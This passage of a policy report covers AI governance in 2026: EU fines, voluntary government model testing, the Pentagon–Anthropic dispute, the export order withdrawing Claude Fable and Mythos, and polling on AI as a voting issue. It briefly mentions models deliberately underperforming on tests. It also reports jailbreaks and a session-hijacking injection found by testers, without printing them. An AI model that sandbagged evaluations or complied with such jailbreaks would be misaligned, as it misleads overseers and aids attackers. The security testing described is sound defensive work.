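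The Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 and has so far used them only to question OpenAI and Anthropic. It can also evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. Fines are limited to 3% of a company's worldwide sales in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Basing the fine on the previous year's sales makes it much smaller for a company that is growing quickly. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports another $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion. Three percent of revenue for the first nine months of the year was about $1 billion in 2026 but only about $77 million in 2025, the year on which a 2026 fine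 would be based. Losing access to the European market would probably be a greater threat to such a company than the fine.

### Testing by consent

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security. The UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with developers. Under these agreements, government specialists test the models, but developers decide whether to give them access.

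Government testers have found real problems. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI could take control of a session about half the time and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that government testers found ways around its safeguards, one of which led it to redesign part of them.

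These results are better evidence for quiet governance than a change in the wording of an official document, because the developers changed their products. But the developers also wanted to fix these flaws, which could have embarrassed them and harmed their customers. A harder case would arise if testers thought a company should not release a model at all. Under the agreements, neither institute can order a developer to delay a release or hand over its next model, which is why Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro before the UK institute had access. Because each institute relies on developers for access to new models, it also has a reason to soften its criticism of earlier ones.

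Testers don't need permission to evaluate a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated downloadable models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI could publish these results without DeepSeek's help, but it could not make DeepSeek fix anything or withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

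Even with better access, test results would be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a model's score. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it may still be harmless in practice. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly without being able to guide an amateur through making a weapon.

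In an invented example, one model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 95 dangerous and 270 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have only a 26% chance of being dangerous. A developer could reasonably object to stopping work because of such a test. Fewer than 1% of the models it cleared would be dangerous, though a clean result would be less reassuring if models deliberately underperformed.

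Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether people without training could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's proposal to require developers to prove that their models are safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because voluntary testing lets the developer go ahead, while Miotti and Wasil's rule would make it wait. A government would need legal authority to impose that rule.

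### What federal buyers ask for

American officials have used purchasing conditions for several purposes, but preventing AI catastrophes has not been the main one.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told its purchasing officials in October how to support the order. A developer may have to document how it steers its model's answers, but people may still be unable to control a model that is shown to be politically neutral.

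The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has also written a standard AI clause for contracts. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for every contract for AI capabilities. Baker Botts, a law firm, warned that the draft would override suppliers' own safety policies. Contractors would have granted the government an irrevocable license to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose," which would have taken priority over conflicting commercial terms.

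Baker Botts also showed how the duty could fall on a company with no power to carry it out. In its example, a business with 200 employees sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a tool for analyzing documents. The business would have to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though it had accepted that developer's standard terms online and could not negotiate them.

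A June redraft pulled back from the sweeping license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The redraft focused on safeguarding data, protected trade secrets and gave suppliers a chance to fix violations before losing a contract. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

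GSA issued the clause on October 1 as a temporary departure from its normal regulations, before formal rulemaking (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19 and included changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Culpepper would expect companies to win changes to a technical rule that few voters follow. But the first draft threatened suppliers' safety policies, so industry lobbying may have protected some safeguards.

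### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had meanwhile made a similar demand of Anthropic. The company had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court record, reports that on February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, and that Amodei refused two days later.

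President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The decision put a $200 million contract at risk and used an authority normally reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

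Hegseth had made the designations under two different laws, so Anthropic (2026) challenged them in two courts. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during an active conflict.

The final rulings differed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the other designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation before it 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).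 The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree to a rehearing. For now, the designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

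### What refusal cost

In March court filings, Anthropic's executives estimated how much the company could lose from the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. They expected to lose at least $150 million a year in revenue from Defense Department contracts. All public-sector customers together were worth more than $500 million a year. If private customers also left, the company could lose "multiple billions" in 2026.

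A buyer's financial leverage over a developer is roughly

(government contracts + private sales lost because of the government's action) / total revenue

Nolan and Franzen's figures imply that Anthropic earned about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms, a pace of $18.8 billion a year. By the third quarter, its yearly pace was $68 billion. The table takes "multiple billions" to mean $2 billion, the lowest amount that fits.

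| Revenue at risk | Amount per year | Share at first-quarter pace | Share at third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contracts | $150 million | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| All public-sector customers | $500 million | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Wider loss, including private customers | $2 billion | 10.6% | 2.9% |

The Defense Department's own contracts gave it very little leverage over Anthropic. Most of the pressure came from the chance that the blacklisting would frighten private customers. According to The Standard's summary, one financial technology company cut a $10 million contract in half, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. Simply not renewing a contract would probably not have had this effect. Lin's ruling blocked the orders that reached beyond Pentagon work, which removed much of the government's leverage.

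Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters despite the dispute. It might have grown faster without the designation, and the executives had a legal reason to stress the damage. Nolan reports that the company also warns in its prospectus of lasting harm to its reputation however the case ends. But the growth suggests that a frontier developer of this size can afford to refuse a government customer. A smaller company that sells mainly to the military would be in a much weaker position.

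The Pentagon could also do without Anthropic. By June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). If several developers sell similar models, a buyer can replace one that refuses its terms, and that developer can make up the lost revenue from other customers. In that case, purchasing rules have more effect on which models the government uses than on how the leading companies train them.

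### Buying weaker safeguards

The Pentagon used purchasing to remove limits that an AI developer had chosen for itself, although supporters of quiet governance often treat purchasing as a way to raise standards. The Pentagon needed no new law to do this, and other developers could see what might happen if they insisted on similar limits.

The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis. Elected governments and courts normally decide what a military may do, and a commander needs to know that equipment will work in an emergency. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses, private companies would have a veto over defense policy. Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The law may also fail to forbid a use that is unsafe or threatens civil rights, especially when the technology is new. Even if the Pentagon was entitled to buy from someone else, calling Anthropic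 a security risk went beyond changing suppliers.

The disputed limits governed how the military could use Claude. They did not cover testing for biological weapons risks or the security of the model itself, so the case does not show that the government wants developers to abandon all safeguards. As a buyer, the government could require outside tests before each release, and a contract might give CAISI access that it cannot demand by itself. But an administration could also drop these conditions or demand fewer restrictions in their place.

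The Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended on November 20 that the government bar Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Most of the pressure would fall on American companies that have built products on these models, because they would have to switch models or give up government business. The Chinese developers would not have to change anything. The ban could keep weakly protected models out of some government systems, but it would exclude models based on their country rather than their safety. The chairmen also want the United States to build up its own open models, and a ban on Chinese ones would not make those harder to misuse.

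## Which AI safety goals can be reached without a new law or treaty

A developer can turn down a government contract or a voluntary test, but some existing laws let US officials give orders. Officials have used these laws to demand information about large training runs and, in June 2026, to force a company to withdraw two models. They probably can't license every frontier model or halt training unless Congress passes a new law.

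### Three statutes and their limits

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis of the chip controls, covers software and technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department can publish a rule for everyone or privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular export. Nvidia received such letters in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

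The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block dealings that involve foreigners. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions. The act exempts "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an AI model's answers may qualify.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information about what companies can produce and make them fill government orders first. It works better for speeding up production than for stopping it, and Congress has to renew most of it every few years.

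Recent Supreme Court rulings make it riskier to build a new program on an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court said an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that the emergency powers act does not authorize tariffs, even though the act lets the president "regulate" imports.

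Export controls have some protection from these rulings. The section of the 2018 act that lets the Commerce Department skip public comment also exempts its export controls from the general law on court review of agencies, which the Court was interpreting in *Loper Bright*. A challenger therefore has to argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the act. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. The department still can't use export law to control something that isn't an export.

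### Nine goals and the powers they need

The table starts with the goals that need the least new authority. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

| Goal | New law needed? | Existing US powers and their limits | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political pledge between states** | No | The president can make one alone, but it binds nobody. | Any government that made it |
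| **Pre-release testing** | No, if developers agree | Officials can test with consent. They can also threaten export controls against a developer that refuses. | The developer or the president |
| **Reporting of large training runs** | Probably not | The Defense Production Act allows surveys of industry. They provide information but don't stop a dangerous run. | The next president |
| **Incident reporting** | Yes, for a national rule | California requires reports of critical safety incidents, and New York will from January 2027. No federal law does so for all developers. | State legislatures, or Congress by overriding them |
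| **Security of model weights** | Yes, for a general standard | Export law can restrict sending weights abroad, and criminal law punishes theft. Neither sets a security standard for every developer. | The Commerce Department, for export rules |
| **Blocking a release** | Yes, for a reliable power | An export order can stop foreigners from using a model. Courts have not decided whether online access is an export. | The Commerce Department or a court |
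| **Licensing frontier models** | Yes | No statute clearly allows it, and courts would probably consider it too important for an agency to decide alone. | Congress |
| **Domestic pause** | Yes | Export and emergency powers concern dealings with foreigners. Training a model at home is usually neither. | Congress |
| **Verified treaty** | Yes | The president can negotiate it, but the Senate or both houses must approve it. Inspectors also need legal access to private data centers. | The president, by withdrawing |

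Officials can do the most where they need only information or consent. They have much less power to make a company stop, and even their power over model weights has shrunk. The Trump administration never enforced the AI diffusion rule's controls on some model weights, and a rule published in November 2026 reversed them, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

### The reporting rule of 2023

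President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. They also had to report very large computing clusters.

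The main threshold was about five times the estimated training computation of GPT-4, so the rule probably covered no model on the market when Biden signed the order. It also did not let officials stop a company that reported an alarming test result. But it would have required companies to tell officials about new models before release, rather than leaving this to their goodwill.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The requirement had lasted less than 15 months, and Trump was able to end it without Congress or a court.

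The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could issue a similar order just as quickly. But companies have less reason to build a good reporting system if they expect the next president to cancel the rule.

An agency can also suspend its own rules. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded export restrictions to cover companies affiliated with those on its blacklist. It suspended the rule in November 2025 and a year later extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

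### The order against Fable and Mythos

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The White House had explicitly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at hacking, and only selected organizations could use it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

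Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

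The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem. The agency concluded that users could remove Fable's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a license to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down worldwide.

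### What each side said

Freifeld (2026) reports in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's letter warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic says the letter included no details and that officials told it about the jailbreak only orally.

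David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls. Several sources told Fox that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the June 2 order.

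People close to Anthropic said it had never refused to fix anything and had told the government about the launch several times. One told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while another told Axios only that the government had not objected. The two sides' accounts may be partly compatible, because Anthropic could have been willing to fix Fable but unwilling to take it offline first.

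They also disagreed about the danger. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exploit-writing task with at least eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones, and all of them succeeded. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

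The comparison is good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little new help, but weaker evidence that nobody could have found a worse one. An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government in the same way because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Officials may therefore have been reacting more to what Fable could do without its safeguards than to what Amazon had made it do.

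### How the order ended

Talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26, Lutnick let a group of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the release but had not ordered it to.

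Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, it had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to require a license again if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to new models. Officials had used threats to get much of what supporters of quiet governance want from voluntary testing.

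### What the expert agencies did

Several expert agencies took part, but the public can't tell how much they influenced the decision. The NSA had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable's release, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. One reason was that Anthropic had given more foreign organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

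CAISI, the government's AI testing center, examined Fable's original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Very strong safeguards can still have a gap, so this doesn't contradict the NSA. Neither agency published an assessment that would let outsiders judge whether the gap justified a shutdown.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. S&P Global (2026) also reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, did not formally review the order. Kessler said the law did not require such a review.

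Political officials have also taken over some of the bureau's rule-writing. Its November rule on remote use of advanced chips was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legality depended on what the government meant by an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

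- **The weights.** Export law fits these best. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks Fable a question, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. The government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to justify anything less than a complete ban.
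- **Any use of the model.** This is the hardest to defend, because the government has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

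Harvard Law Review is unconvinced by one reply the government could make, that access lets foreigners copy a model by training their own on its answers (distillation). Under existing rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the original code from it. The order also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, yet it covered every foreigner in the world.

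No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore make the same threat again. A company that has hours to comply and faces criminal penalties will probably obey first, even if it expects to win in court.

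### A fast power without a standard

The government forced Fable, a frontier model, off the market about a day after Jassy's call. Congress could not have passed a law that quickly, and a public campaign would have taken far longer. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, that speed might have mattered a great deal.

Acting on thin evidence can be reasonable in an emergency. Suppose a shutdown costs C dollars a day, a serious jailbreak would lead to L dollars of damage a day, and attackers could do a share s of that damage with other models anyway. The shutdown is worth its cost if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above

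C / [L × (1 − s)]

In a hypothetical example, the shutdown costs $50 million a day and a serious jailbreak would cause $5 billion of damage a day. If no other model would help attackers, a 1% chance of such a jailbreak is enough to justify the shutdown. If other models could do 90% of the damage, the chance has to be above 10%. The actual controls lasted 18 days. Officials could defend a shutdown on the first night, but they then needed to find out quickly what other models could do.

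The government had not published a test that Fable failed or a level of risk at which it would act. It was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, since the NSA had raised a real concern. But outsiders could not rule that out, because officials had not committed to a standard in advance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime.

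Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models after outside testing, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic now wants a common scale that would score jailbreaks by how much new capability they give, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are for others to find. Such a scale would make decisions more consistent, but the companies drafting it would be helping to decide when the government may stop them.

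Congress would still have to turn any such standard into law. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. That threat may be enough to get a model tested. It does less to address dangers inside a company, because the order restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic's American staff from training another.

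### Europe, Britain and France

The European Union already has the law that the United States lacks. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict any company's sale of a model in the European market, and a developer can challenge the decision in court. But the Commission acts more slowly, as its response to the July break-ins shows.

Britain has no statute for frontier models, so the UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent. The government would need Parliament to pass a law before it could license models or block a release. A prime minister with a majority can usually get one passed more easily than an American president can.

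France relies on the AI Act, which leaves enforcement against general-purpose models to the Commission. France's AI safety institute, INESIA, coordinates existing public laboratories and can't order a company to do anything. France and Britain both control some technology exports through national lists, and both added quantum computers to theirs in 2024. But those controls would not help them much with a model that an American company runs on American servers. In June, both countries lost access to Fable because of a decision in Washington.

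### Treaties, agreements and pledges

American presidents can make four kinds of international commitment:

- A **treaty** binds the country under international law and needs a two-thirds Senate vote.
- A **congressional-executive agreement** is also binding but needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. In 1972 Congress approved a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers this way.
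- A **sole executive agreement** is binding too, but the president makes it alone, using powers the office already has. The 1981 deal that freed American hostages in Iran is an example.
- A **political pledge** is not legally binding. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They needed no legislation, but they also created no way to check.

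A president acting alone probably could not agree to a pause. A 1961 law bars the government from promising to limit American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. That law might cover an agreement to stop developing military AI. The president would also need domestic legal powers to make private companies comply.

Even after the Senate approves a treaty, Congress may need to pass a law to carry it out. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress had to pass a law in 1998 so that international inspectors could visit private chemical plants. An AI treaty that relied on inspecting data centers would probably need a similar law.

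A treaty is also easier to leave than to join. President Trump ended American participation in the INF Treaty in 2019 after six months' notice and without a Senate vote. A law that Congress had passed to carry out a treaty would remain in force until Congress repealed it, so that law may protect a pause better than the treaty itself.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a political pledge called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

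Because the Paris Call isn't a treaty, companies could sign it alongside governments, and American developers could join even though their government didn't. Incident alerts could be useful if the signers send them. But each signer can decide for itself when testing is appropriate, and none faces a penalty for breaking its promise. Anthropic's June promises to the Commerce Department are easier to enforce, because Secretary Lutnick can require a license again if the company breaks them.

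On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal does not bind any government, and he leaves office on December 31, so his successor would have to pursue it.

The UN Security Council can bind all UN members without asking each to ratify a treaty. In 2004 it ordered every country to adopt laws against helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could do something similar for AI, but the United States and China would both have to agree, because each can veto a resolution.

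## Whether AI can still be governed quietly, and what public campaigns have achieved

Licensing, a pause and a verified treaty would all need votes in Congress, whose members worry most about issues that could lose them their seats. Few American voters ranked AI as their top issue in 2026. But the data centers that run it became an election issue, so officials can no longer assume the public will ignore AI altogether.

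### How much voters care

Americans have strong opinions about AI when polls ask only about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked what AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. Ortutay and Sanders describe an AP-NORC poll from the same week in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

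Few voters name AI when they have to choose one issue. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters to say in their own words which issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. About 29% named an economic issue, and AI was not among the answers that at least 4% gave. In May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026). On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters chose the economy as the most important issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy.

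AI polls higher when respondents can call several issues important, as in AP-NORC's October poll, where it reached 35%. EconoTimes reports a Gallup poll from the same month in which 30% of registered voters rated data center construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

AI therefore seems to be a secondary concern for many voters and the main one for very few. Those few could still matter in a close race. If a share p of voters put AI first, and a fraction s of them switch to the same candidate because of it, the margin between two candidates changes by

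2ps

Each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. If AI is the top issue for 1% of voters and half of them switch, the margin moves by one percentage point. That would decide only the closest races, and only if these voters agreed about what they wanted.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in a spring survey that only 6% of senior congressional staffers thought AI or data centers would be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

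### Data centers in the midterms

The staffers may have underestimated how much data centers matter to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites exit polls in which over half of voters called AI data centers a major factor, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having a data center built in their community, both nationally and in every state with a competitive Senate race.

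The exit poll is better evidence that voters were thinking about data centers than that the issue changed their votes. CBS thinks opposition to data centers helped Democrats, because most voters who opposed them backed Democratic candidates, but many of those voters would have chosen a Democrat anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

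Opponents have had more success locally. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers. According to the essay, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In one Pennsylvania town, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures stopped a project.

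The essay contrasts that petition with PauseAI's London march in February, which 300 people attended. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. Local campaigners also had an easier target, because a town council can reject a building permit, while no single official can grant PauseAI's demand for a treaty.

These campaigns have so far had more effect on where companies build than on how they develop AI. A delayed data center may slow a developer that is short of computing power, but the developer can often build elsewhere, and the delay doesn't make its models safer. Protesters mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and land, so a cheaper electricity contract might satisfy many of them.

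### Experiments on raising salience

Campaigners who want to make AI a bigger issue need to know which messages lead people to act. The most discouraging evidence for them comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, the researchers tested competing political narratives about how AI and automation affect the economy. They then measured which policies people wanted and whether they signed petitions on Change.org.

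Many respondents knew little about AI, expected it to harm workers and wanted governments to act. The political narratives moved respondents' policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take part in political action. The narratives also reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI.

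The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a movement on fear of job losses, because it shows that people can agree with a message without acting on it. However, the experiment tested economic narratives, not warnings about extinction. It also tested messages without the personal ties that mattered so much in McAdam's research on Freedom Summer.

In a 2025 study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI, some about catastrophic risks and others about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from problems such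 as bias, but the experiments measured concern, which may not lead people to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues' 2025 study, which found that messages about jobs and children did best and extinction did worst, asked more directly about action. Its American respondents saw four messages at a time, drawn at random from a set of 18. They picked the most and least compelling and repeated this 15 times. A simple score for a message in this kind of test is

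(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

A message that people saw 100 times, chose as most compelling 40 times and chose as least compelling 15 times would score 0.25. The scores only compare messages, so they could stay the same if every message became twice as persuasive. The last-placed message might still persuade some people. The study also lacked a control group that saw no messages, and it did not observe whether anyone took action.

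In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children were more consistent, since all three did well.

A British trial from March 2026 produced a different ranking. According to the founder's essay, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

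Extinction came last in both studies, so that result is fairly convincing. Jobs came first in the American study and well behind the environment in the British one, but the American study did not include an environmental message. The rankings aren't enough to decide what campaigners should say. A message about electricity bills may recruit ten times as many people as one about extinction and still produce less pressure for safety rules, if only one in twenty of those recruits goes on to support such rules. ControlAI's British campaign also got more than 100 legislators to sign a statement about extinction without first persuading the public.

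### Whether radicals help or hurt moderates

Protesters may also affect how people see other groups in the same movement. Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It can help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

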